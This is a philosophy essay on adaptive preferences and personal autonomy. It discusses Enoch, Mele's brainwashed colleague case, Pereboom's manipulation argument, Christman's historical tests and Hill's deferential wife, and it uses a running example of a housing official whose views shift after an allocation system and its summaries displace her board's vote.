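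Enoch reaches a similar view by distinguishing reasons to want a thing from reasons to be in the state of wanting it. If a rich eccentric offers someone money to believe that the number of stars is even, the money makes the belief profitable but is no evidence that it's true. Similarly, the pain of wanting unreachable grapes gives the fox a reason to be rid of the desire, but it doesn't make the grapes less desirable. Enoch thinks adaptive preferences are usually irrational in this respect, though they may still be the most sensible ones to have, as when someone is trapped in a bad marriage and believing she wants it may help her survive.

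But he denies that irrational preferences are therefore any less a person's own. This seems right, since people make many reasoning mistakes that are entirely their own. Bovens's test and the one in the 2020 article may identify what is wrong with the fox's thinking without settling whether his indifference to the grapes is autonomous.

### Injustice in the history of a preference

Enoch's own answer relies on his two values of autonomy, sovereignty and non-alienation. Adaptation doesn't threaten sovereignty, because the fox still has the final say over what he eats. So if an adaptive preference is less than autonomous, it must be because it lacks non-alienation, which means living by one's own deep commitments.

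Enoch first considers Frankfurt's test, using the example of a woman in a community where wives customarily go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers to go hungry, approves of that preference, and feels no inner conflict about it, so she would pass the test. Enoch thinks her lack of conflict makes her less autonomous, because it indicates how deeply the oppression has affected her.

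The content of her preference cannot be the problem either. Another woman might go hungry for her husband purely out of love, where nobody expects it of her, and Enoch sees no failure of autonomy in that. Someone might also use unjust means to replace a bad preference with a good one, and the new preference would be defective despite its content.

This leaves the preference's history, and many theorists try to list in morally neutral terms the histories that undermine autonomy, usually coercion and manipulation. Enoch objects that the hungry woman need not have experienced either, and he doubts that anyone can define coercion without moral terms. He also asks what the items on such a list have in common.

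Enoch proposes that a preference is less autonomous when injustice towards the person helped to shape it. This doesn't apply to the fox in the fable, because nobody wronged him. But suppose the grapes were rightfully his and within easy reach, and Aesop moved them because he needed a story. If the fox then stopped wanting them, his indifference would not be fully his own. This is because, Enoch argues, someone who acts on a preference she has only because others wronged her is not the author of that part of her life, but more like a piece in their game.

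An injustice somewhere in a preference's history isn't enough to make the preference less autonomous. If kidnappers hold a man for years in a room that happens to contain a piano, and he comes to love playing it, that love is his own, because the injustice of his captivity is incidental to it. Enoch admits that he can't state precisely what kind of causal link is required. Autonomy also comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. A preference may also be less autonomous because the person rejects it or because it rests on a false belief.

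Enoch's argument against neutral histories does not clearly refute Colburn, whose idea of covert influence is morally neutral yet has a unifying rationale. Enoch could better reply that oppression can be open. The hungry woman may know that she learned to eat last from custom, and think the custom was right. If so, the influence on her is not covert, and Colburn would need another reason to doubt that the preference is hers.

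The obvious objection to Enoch's test is that applying it requires first deciding what is unjust. He replies that we rarely need a complete theory of justice, because many injustices are beyond dispute, and that it is natural to consider justice when asking whether a preference is someone's own. A demanding theory of justice might imply that most preferences are not fully autonomous. Enoch finds this sad but believable, and blames it on the state of the world.

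His reply works for the woman who goes hungry, but less well where people disagree about who is entitled to decide, as they often do when someone accepts reduced influence. Two neighbours might agree on every fact about Rosa's psychology and still disagree about whether her contentment is her own, because one thinks the council was entitled to end the board's vote and the other does not. The council could not settle their argument by pointing to her contentment, because the neighbours would have to settle it before they could judge how much her contentment counts. Rossi's objection to "father knows best" does not face this difficulty.

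Enoch's test still works when the injustice lies in how the council acted. If the council broke the town charter, or lied to the board about what it was voting for, people can recognise the injustice even if they disagree about whether machines should allocate houses.

### Rosa without her vote

Suppose the council has given the system the final decision, and the board now only hears the results. A year later, Rosa sincerely says she wouldn't take her vote back if the council offered it.

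Perhaps her wish for it faded. She was angry at first, could do nothing about it, and by spring had stopped thinking about it. When a colleague mentions the old hearings, she says they were mostly theatre, which she never said while running them. Elster would compare her to the fox. Colburn would too, provided her opinion of hearings depends on her not realising where it came from. By the 2020 article's account, her reasoning is mistaken. Rosa used to value hearings because a family refused a home could put its case to someone with the power to change the decision. The council's vote didn't make that any less valuable, so it gave her no reason to start calling hearings theatre.

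Enoch's answer would depend on what the council did. If it acted within its powers and dealt honestly with the board, Rosa may be reasoning badly, but no injustice makes her preference less her own. If it took away a vote she had a right to, her preference has an autonomy deficit, even though her mental state is the same in both cases. The injustice would normally have to be towards Rosa herself. If ending the hearings wronged only the applicants, her acceptance of the change could still be fully autonomous.

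Or perhaps Rosa chose to stop minding. She saw that the vote wasn't coming back and that resentment was spoiling her evenings. She stopped reading the council's minutes, joined the allotment committee, and reminded herself when she felt bitter that she had done the job well while it lasted. She still thinks the hearings were worth holding, but she no longer wants to hold them. This is character planning, and both Elster and Colburn can count the result as autonomous. Her reasons contain no error either, because she let the loss change what she pursues but not what she thinks of hearings.

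Enoch thinks Elster's contrast between planned and unplanned change is too simple, and this version of Rosa shows why. If the council wronged her, she deliberately changed her character to adapt to a wrong. A shopkeeper who trains herself not to miss what a thief took also knows what she is doing, but the thief still determined what she had to stop wanting. Enoch allows that a person can make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding how the injustice shaped it and then endorsing it, as long as her motives for endorsing it don't have the same flaw. Rosa might endorse her new indifference because she has found that she likes allotments better than housing. If she endorses it only because the council left her nothing better to want, her endorsement has the same flaw as the preference.

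In a different version, Rosa spent the year studying the evidence. She took two hundred old cases from the town archive and compared the board's decisions and the system's recommendations with what later happened to the families. The board had turned away people in the worst housing more often than the system would have. Rosa has always wanted homes to go to those in greatest need, and she now believes the system is better at finding them. None of these philosophers would call this sour grapes, since her preference changed because she learned something relevant. Even if the council acted unjustly, her preference may still be autonomous on Enoch's view, which allows for this when injustice helped to cause a preference but something else would have been enough to produce it.

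The timing is still a reason for some suspicion, because Rosa began her study after she had lost the vote, when it would have been a comfort to learn that she wasn't needed. The fox also had a belief to support his preference, that the grapes were sour. It would help to know whether she looked as hard for the system's mistakes as for the board's, and whether two hundred cases would have convinced her while she still had a vote to lose. If her acceptance rests on evidence, it should also weaken when the evidence does, so this Rosa should want her vote back if next year's figures show the system turning away the families it used to find.

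Her study also concerns only how well the system allocates homes. If she once valued having a say for its own sake, as a resident of the town, the figures gave her no reason to stop. She might reasonably conclude that better allocation matters more, and accept the arrangement with some regret. But if she no longer sees any loss in it, her evidence explains only part of the change, and the rest may have arisen as the fox's distaste for grapes did.

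## Two colleagues with the same values, one of them brainwashed

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele introduced a case in which other people change a woman's values, and she could not discover this by examining her own mind. The case has shaped much of the debate about history and autonomy, and Mele returned to it in *Manipulated Agents* (2019).

### Ann and Beth

Killmister recounts the following case in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*. Ann and Beth are philosophers at the same university. Ann works long hours, has given up her outside interests to do so, and is happy with that choice. Beth wants a rounded life and limits her hours. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he arranges for someone to alter Beth's brain without her knowledge. Beth now has Ann's values, ranked as Ann ranks them, and has lost the old values that competed with them. She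 reflects on her new passion for philosophy and embraces it.

For Mele, valuing something means only being motivated towards it and believing it good, so the procedure changed both what Beth wants and what she thinks worth wanting. Christman's hypnotist did much the same to his victim, but if we consider the victim alone, we might suspect that her attitudes don't fit together somewhere. The comparison with Ann removes that suspicion, because Beth's attitudes fit together just as Ann's do, and nobody thinks anything is wrong with Ann's.

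The argument against structural theories runs as follows:

1. After the procedure, Beth's attitudes fit together exactly as Ann's do.
2. Structural theories consider only this fit.
3. So a structural theory must treat Ann's devotion to philosophy and Beth's alike.
4. Ann's devotion is autonomous and Beth's is not.
5. So the way a person's attitudes fit together now is not enough to make a preference autonomous.

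Some philosophers deny the first step. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) reports David Shoemaker's suggestion that victims of mind control cannot reflect critically on the attitudes implanted in them, which would mean that Beth and Ann differ now. Weimer replies that the brainwashers need not damage Beth's ability to reflect. They can make the new values so central that she uses them to judge everything else, which is presumably how Ann's values work too.

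The fourth step rests on intuition, which Mele supports in his 2019 book with a more violent example. Sally used to be petty and somewhat cruel, and through hard work she became one of the kindest people alive. One night, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people, and the next day she murders a neighbour. Mele thinks Sally is not morally responsible for the murder. According to Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*, most participants in experiments with similar cases seem to agree. This partly supports the intuition about Beth, but their answers concerned responsibility, and it is disputed whether responsibility and autonomy go together.

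### Mele's historical condition

In 1995 Mele proposed that a person does not autonomously possess a value if she is compelled to have it. She is compelled if all of the following are true:

1. She came to have the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life.
2. Because of the bypassing, she is practically unable to shed the value.
3. She did not arrange or carry out the bypassing herself.
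4. She has no other attitudes, and had none earlier, that would support her identifying with the value. Attitudes that are themselves unsheddable products of bypassing she didn't ask for do not count.

Mele's own term is "pro-attitude", which covers desires and preferences as well as values.

The capacities in the first part include assessing and revising one's values, and identifying with a value after informed reflection. A colleague who thinks Beth is wasting her talent has to give her some reason to agree, which she can reject, whereas the dean's technicians bypass her judgment.

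In the second part, a value is practically unsheddable when a person can neither get rid of it nor weaken it much during the period in question. She can't bring about the conditions that would let her do so, and they won't arise by themselves. Many people have such values, and this need not make them less autonomous. Mele gives the example of a devoted father who could not stop caring about his children if he tried. His devotion is not compelled as long as it developed through his own capacities.

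The third part makes an exception for people who choose to bind themselves, as Odysseus did when he had his crew hold him back from the Sirens. If Beth had hired the brainwashers to help her finish a book, her new values would not count as compelled. Arranging a process is more than consenting to it. A patient who signs a form that someone puts in front of her has consented to a procedure but has not arranged it. Mele's 1995 wording requires the person to have arranged the bypassing, while his later wording refers to consent.

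Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, gives an example that helps with the fourth part. Subliminal advertising makes someone want to give money to charity. She later learns the cause of her desire and objects to the method, but she thinks giving to charity is good. If she thinks so because of values she held all along, the desire can be hers. This reasoning doesn't apply to Beth, because the values that lead her to approve of her devotion came from the same procedure as the devotion.

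Mele's condition describes one way a value can fail to be autonomous. A value that lacks even one of the four features is not compelled, but it may fail to be autonomous for another reason.

The 2019 condition concerns responsibility for actions and, as Cyr points out, no longer mentions unsheddable values. Mele (2025) restates it in *Moral Responsibility*. A person is not responsible for an action if three things are true. First, for years her values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing, and she was responsible for having those values. Second, very recent manipulation, without her consent and through no fault of her own, "suddenly and radically transformed" her values so that the action attracts her. Third, the new values either leave her unable to do otherwise, in the sense in which Martin Luther said he could do no other, or leave her able to do otherwise only because of other implanted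 values. Sally fits this description, but Beth may not, since wanting a rounded life hardly rules out ever wanting to work late.

Killmister objects mainly that the 1995 condition would disqualify much of what children learn. Small children have not yet developed the relevant capacities, and Mele counts undeveloped capacities as bypassed. Many of the attitudes people acquire at that age are also unsheddable, including love for their parents and respect for evidence. An adult may later endorse these attitudes, but she then relies on a respect for reasons that she also acquired before she could assess it. If that makes her endorsement worthless, hardly anyone is autonomous. Mele's later condition avoids the difficulty, because small children have no long-standing values to overturn. But it does so by covering only sudden reversals in people whose characters have already formed, and most influences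 on adults are slower.

### Is Beth autonomous after all?

Frankfurt would reject the fourth step of the argument. He thinks that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire that is well integrated with his other attitudes, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted by Mele). That remark is about responsibility, but in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr quote him as saying that how autonomous a choice is doesn't depend on the origin of the conditions that led to it.

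Philosophers who share this view often point out that ordinary life can change people as radically as brainwashing. Some new parents and religious converts report that their values changed in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, and we don't usually conclude that the new values aren't their own. But a new parent spends months with the child, and what she sees helps her judge whether the child is worth caring about. Pettigrew's Holt came to value parenthood this way. The technicians gave Beth nothing that would help her judge whether philosophy is worth her evenings.

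Pugh also thinks that Beth is autonomous, at least in the sense that matters in medicine. Suppose that after the brainwashing she develops a condition that will paralyse her unless she has an operation, and that the operation will probably lower her IQ by five points. The old Beth would have accepted it at once. The new Beth, who cares only for philosophy, refuses. Pugh thinks this refusal is clearly autonomous. He explains the intuition that it isn't with Gary Watson's distinction between conduct that is attributable to a person, because it expresses her ends, and conduct for which she is accountable. Beth's conduct is attributable to her, which Pugh thinks is enough for autonomy.

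According to De Marco and Cyr, John Martin Fischer takes the reverse position, that victims of manipulation lack autonomy but may still be responsible for what they do. So philosophers can agree that something is wrong in these cases while disagreeing about whether the victim has lost autonomy or responsibility. This weakens the fourth step, which requires the victim to have lost autonomy.

Pugh's medical case doesn't settle the matter, because doctors might have to respect Beth's refusal even if her values are not her own. They are the only values she now has, and nobody else has a better claim to decide for her. A different test is whether others may rely on her consent, say when the dean asks her to teach an extra course and she eagerly agrees. He can hardly appeal to approval that he manufactured. But this might be only because he wronged her, and a stranger who knew nothing of the procedure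 could perhaps rely on her agreement in good faith. If the stranger found out, however, he would have some reason to hesitate, and that reason could only come from the history of her enthusiasm.

### Agents with no history

If autonomy depends on history, someone without a history may seem unable to be autonomous. Mele imagines such a person, Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with a full set of beliefs, desires and values. She has never done anything, but she can shed any of her values at will, and it is hard to say why they would not be hers.

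Philosophers call such beings instant agents, and some doubt that they are possible. On Donald Davidson's theory of the mind, thoughts get their content partly from a person's past dealings with the world, so Athena would at first have no thoughts. Mele therefore adds another example, the minuteling. Scientists grow a human body that has never been conscious, give it a copy of a real person's psychology, including apparent memories, and wake it up for one minute. Its attitudes derive from someone who did have dealings with the world, so Davidson's objection doesn't apply. Mele takes no position on whether a minuteling is responsible for what it decides in that minute.

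These examples count against positive historical requirements, under which a person must have acted or formed her values in the right way before she can be responsible. Mele's requirement is negative, so a person only has to lack a certain kind of history. Athena meets it because she has no history at all. Ishtiyaque Haji similarly holds that a responsible agent need not have a past, but if she has one, it must be of the right sort.

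A structural theorist may ask why, if Athena can own values that appeared in her from nowhere, Beth can't own values that appeared overnight. Mele can answer that Athena lost nothing, whereas Beth had spent years working out how she wanted to live and the procedure wiped out the results. This answer is persuasive, but it makes the wrong done to Beth depend as much on what she lost as on how she got her new values. It would be less helpful for someone whose earlier values were weak or unformed.

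### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue more broadly that people could not be responsible for their actions if determinism were true. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists disagree with Pereboom and believe that responsibility is possible in such a world. In each of Pereboom's four cases, a man named Plum kills a man named White for selfish reasons. Plum reasons normally, responds to reasons and approves of his own desires.

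- In the first case, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish and ensures that he will decide to kill White.
- In the second, manipulators program him in advance so that he will one day behave as they intend.
- In the third, he grows up in a selfish society that instils the same tendencies.
- In the fourth, he has the same tendencies and does the same thing in an ordinary deterministic world, where nobody has manipulated him.

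Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and that the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in all four. The argument concerns responsibility, but a parallel one would threaten Mele's contrast between Ann and Beth, because in a deterministic world factors beyond Ann's control also produced her devotion to philosophy.

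Compatibilists have two main answers. Those who give the soft-line reply agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case but argue that this case differs from the fourth. Some say the difference is that the first case involves a manipulator. Mele and others say it is that Plum's capacities are bypassed, which can also happen when nobody intends it. Determinism does not imply bypassing, since a person in a deterministic world can still assess her values and revise them. The second case is harder for this reply, because the manipulators finish before Plum has developed any capacities they could bypass.

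Hard-line replies accept that Plum may be responsible even in the first case. Michael McKenna recommends starting from the fourth case, where an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should stay open-minded about the first case too. Pereboom's assumption that the cases don't differ therefore supports neither side by itself, since what follows depends on which case one is surer about.

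The assumption is doubtful because differences that look too small to matter one at a time can add up. In *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, De Marco (2022) suggests that responsibility comes in degrees and declines as the change to a person's values becomes more severe, or as she has less chance to evaluate it. If autonomy also comes in degrees, Beth could be much less autonomous than Ann even without a sharp line anywhere between the first case and the last.

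### Developing, keeping and acting on a value

So far "her devotion is autonomous" has covered several claims, and some can be true when others are false. Mele distinguishes autonomously developing an attitude, autonomously possessing it over a period, and being autonomous in how it influences what one does. His example is Alice, an addiction specialist who decides, after careful thought, to make herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She develops the craving autonomously. Later she learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and decides to end it, but the craving persists, and from then on she does not possess it autonomously.

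Weimer points out that the 1995 condition misses this. Alice brought about her craving through her own judgment, so the craving did not bypass her judgment and, under that condition, she is not compelled to have it. Requiring that a person be able to shed her values would go too far, because it would disqualify Luther and the devoted father. In an earlier paper, Mele had required only that she be able to shed a value if she rationally judges that she should. Weimer thinks this is still too weak. He describes another addict, who has the willpower to give up heroin but whose addiction prevents her from ever thinking clearly about whether to do so. She would pass Mele's test, although she is as stuck with her addiction as Alice is.

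Weimer therefore holds that a person keeps a value autonomously only if she is disposed and able to review it when important new evidence turns up, and able to give it up if the review goes against it. Luther could meet this requirement even if he could do no other at the time. But if someone had shown him good evidence that a rebellious translator had forged the biblical passages he relied on, and he couldn't take it in, we would begin to doubt that he was in control of his convictions.

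The third aspect concerns action. Mele requires that a person be able to make and carry out plans with some chance of success. Weimer objects that this requirement confuses pursuing a goal autonomously with achieving it. He thinks the person need only be able to decide for herself whether and how to act on the value, so a campaigner whose cause is hopeless can still be acting autonomously.

A person who didn't develop a value autonomously can't go back and do so, but she may still come to possess it autonomously. Pugh's donor does this when she learns about the advertising, thinks about charity and decides to go on giving. Pugh notes that covert influence makes this less likely, because a person who doesn't notice that her values have changed has no occasion to reconsider them. Beth has noticed, but on Mele's view, reflection can make her devotion her own only if it draws on something the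 technicians didn't put there. If they had left her old attachment to her friends intact, she could at least ask how her new working hours were affecting those friendships.

A person can also choose a value freely and later stop holding it autonomously. This would happen with Ann's devotion if she became unable to consider anything that counted against her way of life.

### Did the summaries bypass Rosa's reasoning?

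Rosa's case is less clear. The summaries were accurate but listed hearings under "delays". The easiest way to decide whether they left her compelled to value speed is to start with the later parts of Mele's condition.

Rosa did not arrange any bypassing. The board adopted the assistant, and she may have voted for it, but she agreed only to let it help with the paperwork.

It is less clear whether she can shed the value. She could read the old case files, and a week with them might well revive her regard for hearings. But she would now consider that week wasted, so she has no motive to try. Mele counts a person as unable to shed a value when her psychological constitution prevents her from bringing about the conditions for change. He may or may not mean to include someone who could easily do so but sees no point in it.

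Under the fourth part, Rosa might not count as compelled at all. She always wanted families to have an answer before winter, which supports her new regard for speed, but her old belief that applicants deserve a hearing opposes it. If one supporting attitude is enough to rule out compulsion, Rosa is not compelled, but then perhaps Beth isn't either, since she presumably liked philosophy enough to make it her career.

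The remaining possibility is that the summaries bypassed Rosa's reasoning. In Pugh's clearest example of bypassing, prison authorities found that exposing inmates to a particular shade of pink sharply reduced violence, although the colour gave nobody a reason to be peaceful. The summaries reached Rosa through her reading and reasoning, and they told her things that bear on how a housing board should work, so on this comparison her reasoning was not bypassed.

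But a summary can influence a reader through order and repetition as well as content. Suppose the waiting times always came first, and Rosa would have cared less about them if they had come last. The facts were the same either way, so her assessment of them can't explain the difference. As for repetition, the figures changed every week, but the hundredth reminder that waiting is hard on families gave her no reason she hadn't had after the first. If it still made her care more about waiting, something other than a new reason caused the change. But repetition can also help a busy person remember what she already thinks is important.

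Selection works differently, because the summaries left out what refused families used to say at their hearings, and Rosa formed her judgment without it. One could say that this bypassed her capacity to compare speed with being heard, or equally that her capacities worked normally on the information she had. Pugh treats this kind of influence separately, as informational manipulation, and admits that it can be hard to distinguish from helping someone to understand.

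Mele's wording does not settle which description is right, because it does not specify whether an influence must avoid a person's capacities completely or only in part, or whether to judge the summaries separately or together. If only complete avoidance counts, Rosa's reasoning was never bypassed, and hardly any influence that works through language could bypass anyone's. If partial avoidance is enough, the board's first chairman also bypassed her reasoning, since he too chose what to mention and repeated it often. De Marco accepts that many everyday influences probably involve bypassing, but replies that bypassing alone doesn't undermine responsibility. That is reasonable, but the verdict on Rosa then depends more on the other parts of the condition, which are also unclear in her case.

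De Marco also considers a man who is slightly influenced throughout his life by a machine that emits random radio signals. He doubts that these influences would remove the man's responsibility, even if each one bypassed the man's capacities. But he stipulates that the man's new values do not come from a radical reversal. Rosa read about 150 summaries. Each may have moved her very little, but together they may have reversed her view of what a housing board is for. Mele's 2019 condition does not cover her, because nothing happened to her suddenly. A slow change gives a person more time to notice and object, but that helps only if something prompts them to look.

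Bypassing may be the wrong concept for this kind of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation, including fixing someone's attention on one frightening aspect of a choice and making someone doubt their own judgment so that they rely on advice. Both work through what the person thinks. *Interpersonal Manipulation* goes further, arguing that counterexamples have severely weakened accounts that explain manipulation as the bypassing of rationality. If so, the summaries could have engaged Rosa's reasoning and still undermined her autonomy.

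Asking Rosa what changed her mind might not help much either. She would probably mention the waiting families, and she would be sincere. But Doris (2018) notes in his *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* that psychological research has found people are routinely mistaken about the origins of their behaviour. It would be more informative to compare her with members of other boards who received the same facts under different headings.

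It is easier to find out whether Rosa now keeps the value autonomously. Suppose a court overturns four of the system's refusals because nobody had heard the applicants, each of whom had something to say that was not in the file. On Weimer's account, it matters whether Rosa can treat this as evidence about what hearings are for, and change her mind if it persuades her. If she can see the judgment only as four more delays, she no longer controls her preference for speed, however she acquired it.

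## A person raised to defer to others

People deliberately changed Beth's values overnight. Upbringing can also lead someone to want little say over her own life, without anyone intending it. The standard example comes from the philosopher Thomas Hill.

### The deferential wife and the willing slave

Hill's deferential wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his job, treating her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. He doesn't defer to her about other things in return. She seldom forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She says nobody is trampling on her rights, and in Hill's words she is "quite glad, and proud" to serve him. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, stresses that the law does not subject her to her husband, as it might have done in Victorian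 England, so she could refuse him.

The wife's preference is about who decides, unlike Beth's new preference for philosophy or the fox's about grapes. She would rather someone else decide, and feminist philosophers usually suppose that she learned this preference from a society that expects wives to serve.

Frankfurt's test gives no reason to doubt her autonomy, since she seems to endorse her deference wholeheartedly. Knutzen reports that Gerald Dworkin also counts such a wife as autonomous, because she defers freely. This would help explain why outsiders should rescue a slave or a victim of brainwashing but leave her alone. Paul Benson and Andrea Westlund think deference this deep is a defect in her autonomy even if she chose it.

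An older example is the man who willingly sells himself into slavery. John Stuart Mill argued that he gives up every later use of his liberty, and that a principle of liberty can't require that he be free to do this. The wife yields one decision at a time and could stop tomorrow, whereas the slave can't. But the two may have come to want submission in the same way, and the slave may have thought about it for longer. So whether a person's wish to have less say is her own is a separate question from whether she governs her life once she has the wish, and philosophers who disagree about the wife are sometimes answering different questions.

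### Would she have resisted?

John Christman developed his theory of autonomy to deal with upbringing as well as manipulation. He first set it out in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), and Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
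2. Her lack of resistance did not arise, or would not have arisen, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. The reflection involved is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Minimal rationality requires only that the person's beliefs not plainly contradict one another and that her preferences be transitive, so that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, she also prefers tea to milk. Mele noticed that this requirement applies only to her reflection on how the desire developed, so she could be quite irrational about it now. Christman told him in a letter that he also wanted to require rationality in the present.

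Christman declined to list the processes that destroy autonomy because, he said, for any process on such a list he could imagine a person who autonomously wanted her choices formed that way. Mele's condition, which disqualifies some values because they bypassed a person's judgment, doesn't let her decide which processes are acceptable.

The idea of resistance is hard to apply when the process began in childhood. Suppose the wife was six when her mother began praising her for giving up her turn. She could have noticed the praise, but it is hard to say what resisting it would have involved, or what reason a six-year-old would have had to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from Benson that someone who has absorbed a norm deeply enough would probably not have resisted it even if she had seen exactly what was happening.

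### Would she disown it now?

In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman replaced the question about resistance with one about alienation. The new test covers a person's "basic organizing values and commitments" as well as particular desires. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes all five conditions, under which a person is autonomous with respect to a value if:

1. She is competent to form effective intentions to act on it, and has the social, bodily, emotional and intellectual abilities that this takes.
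2. She has the general capacity to reflect critically on the value and on the other basic things that motivate her.
3. We imagine her reflecting on it critically, in a sustained way and over a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of the historical processes that gave rise to it.
4. In that case she would not be alienated from it. That is, she would not feel and judge that the value has no place in an acceptable story of her life, as her practical identity over time organises that story.
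5. No reflection-distorting factors constrain the reflection we are imagining.

A practical identity is roughly the set of roles and commitments, such as being a mother or a Methodist, through which someone understands what she is doing. Christman intends the five conditions together to be generally sufficient for autonomy.

Rodríguez Apólito (2020) explains in *Limiting Heteronomy* that on the 2009 test, the person judges the value and not the process that produced it. A woman may think that her parents were far too strict and still be content with the character their strictness gave her. The fact that she would have resisted the strictness counts against her autonomy on the 1991 test, but it need not on the 2009 test.

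The history still matters because learning it may change how she feels about the value. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman describes a revolutionary who has suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured. If the revolutionary is devoted to the cause only because of the torture, and would disavow the cause if she learned this, her autonomy is in question.

Christman uses "alienation" to mean a strong reaction to a trait. The person feels bad about the trait and constricted by it, as if by an outside force, and wants to reject it or at least resist its effects. Someone who wryly accepts her own contradictions isn't alienated. Christman adds that an autonomous person must be able to change the traits that alienate her, since otherwise an addict who perfectly understood his misery would count as autonomous. She need not be able to change the traits she accepts.

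His examples of distorting factors include drugs that prevent concentration, torture or intimidation that keeps someone from considering other ideas, and an education that severely limited a person's chances to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions. The last example could apply to the deferential wife, depending on facts about her schooling and family that Hill's description leaves out.

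### Why the reflection is imaginary

Few people ever review their values in light of their history, so a theory that required this would deny autonomy to most adults. Reflection can also do damage. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering whether her marriage is worth it. Even if she has decided that it is, her husband will be shaken. A person's own commitment can likewise weaken because she has examined it. If the test requires only hypothetical reflection, she can pass it without causing this damage.

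For Christman, autonomy depends on how a person's reflection on her traits would turn out. He thinks the capacity to reflect, which is all Dworkin required in his later work, is not enough, because someone may have it, never use it, and go on living by traits she would find unacceptable if she did.

But reflection can be wrong. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue while still married to someone else, and when he reflects on his feelings he tells himself they are only a relative's concern. Christman uses the example to show that what people conclude on reflection may be less authentic than the emotions they condemn. Requiring sustained reflection under varied conditions gives some protection, since Jude could hardly have kept believing his explanation every time he saw Sue with another man, but it helps less when someone has the same blind spot in all conditions.

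Quante asks whose standards the imagined reflection should use. If we imagine the person reflecting with her actual psychology, she may approve only because of her upbringing. If we use general standards of what it is reasonable to reject, the test no longer depends on her own biography, as it was meant to. The meaning of "alienation" is also a problem. Hardly anyone is autonomous if it covers any negative judgment about oneself, but nearly everyone passes the test if it covers only a rejection so deep that the person can't present a settled self to others. Quante also observes that a person who judges one of her own traits harshly is exercising her autonomy.

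His alternative is to presume that people are autonomous until someone gives a good reason to doubt it in a particular case. Doctors and shopkeepers already treat adults this way, and probably should. The presumption doesn't resolve the case of the deferential wife, because philosophers disagree about whether her upbringing is a good reason for doubt.

### When the upbringing shapes the answer

Suppose someone tells the wife the whole story of how she came to defer. Her mother praised her for it, her church taught it, and the girls who argued didn't marry. She may reply that she was lucky to have such a mother. She isn't alienated from her deference, and the history makes her fonder of it. If her schooling was ordinary, she passes Christman's test.

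Substantive theorists think a test with this result must be missing something. The philosopher Natalie Stoljar holds that a preference is not autonomous if it rests on false and oppressive norms, such as the norm that motherhood makes a woman worthier. The wife's belief that her interests matter less than her husband's is also false, so on this view her preference is not autonomous even if she reviews it and is content with it. Killmister objects that Stoljar has not explained how a false norm damages autonomy. If autonomy just means freedom from oppressive norms, then the theory restates the intuition about the wife without supporting it.

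Benson's later view requires a person to regard herself as competent to answer for what she does, but it doesn't rule out any particular preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor she trusts, treats her as mentally unstable. She comes to believe him and loses confidence in everything she does. She reasons as well as ever, and she would not have resisted the process, because it gave her seemingly scientific grounds for believing she was unstable. Benson explains convincingly what she has lost. But Hill's wife seems to meet his requirement. She is proud, would answer for her conduct at length if a neighbour criticised it, and is doing very well by the standards she has absorbed.

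Marina Oshana requires that an autonomous person actually have authority over the main matters of her life, so the wife's state of mind can't settle whether she is autonomous. A medieval serf whose lord controlled his daily routine was not autonomous, even if he was thoughtful and satisfied. This is the simplest explanation of what is wrong with willing slavery, since it doesn't require finding a flaw in the slave's thinking. For the same reason, it doesn't show that his wish to be a slave was not his own. Oshana's theory concerns how people live, so she could agree with Christman that someone had autonomously chosen a life without autonomy. Michael Garnett similarly thinks that deferential wives live "ghost-written" lives, which lack a kind of autonomy even when the wives have chosen them autonomously.

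### People who defer for their own reasons

Procedural theorists reply that ruling out preferences because of their content insults people who have chosen deference after thinking about it. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live largely secluded at home and veil in public. They say that seclusion limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty it expresses and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating such women as dupes. They have weighed the costs, and an outsider who declares that their preference can't be their own has not answered their reasons for it.

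Marilyn Friedman applies the same reply to the case of a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Friedman thinks the woman's decision to stay can be autonomous if those beliefs are what she really cares about, even though staying puts her future autonomy at risk. Autonomy is one value among several, and the woman has ranked it below another. But Friedman also says choices made under coercion are a less reliable guide to what someone cares about, and that a woman who rejects norms that devalue her autonomy is more autonomous than one who lives by them.

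Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, adds that substantive theories invite paternalism, and cites Oshana's own statement that strong intervention is sometimes necessary to preserve a person's autonomy. This argument is weaker than Narayan's, because doubting whether the wife's preference is her own doesn't entitle anyone to interfere in her marriage.

The charge of disrespect is strongest when people can say what they gain and lose by deferring. The deferential wife in Hill's example may not be able to say this. If she has hardly any interests apart from her husband's, she has little to weigh against his wishes, and respecting her reasons may amount to respecting his.

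### Julie and Meredith

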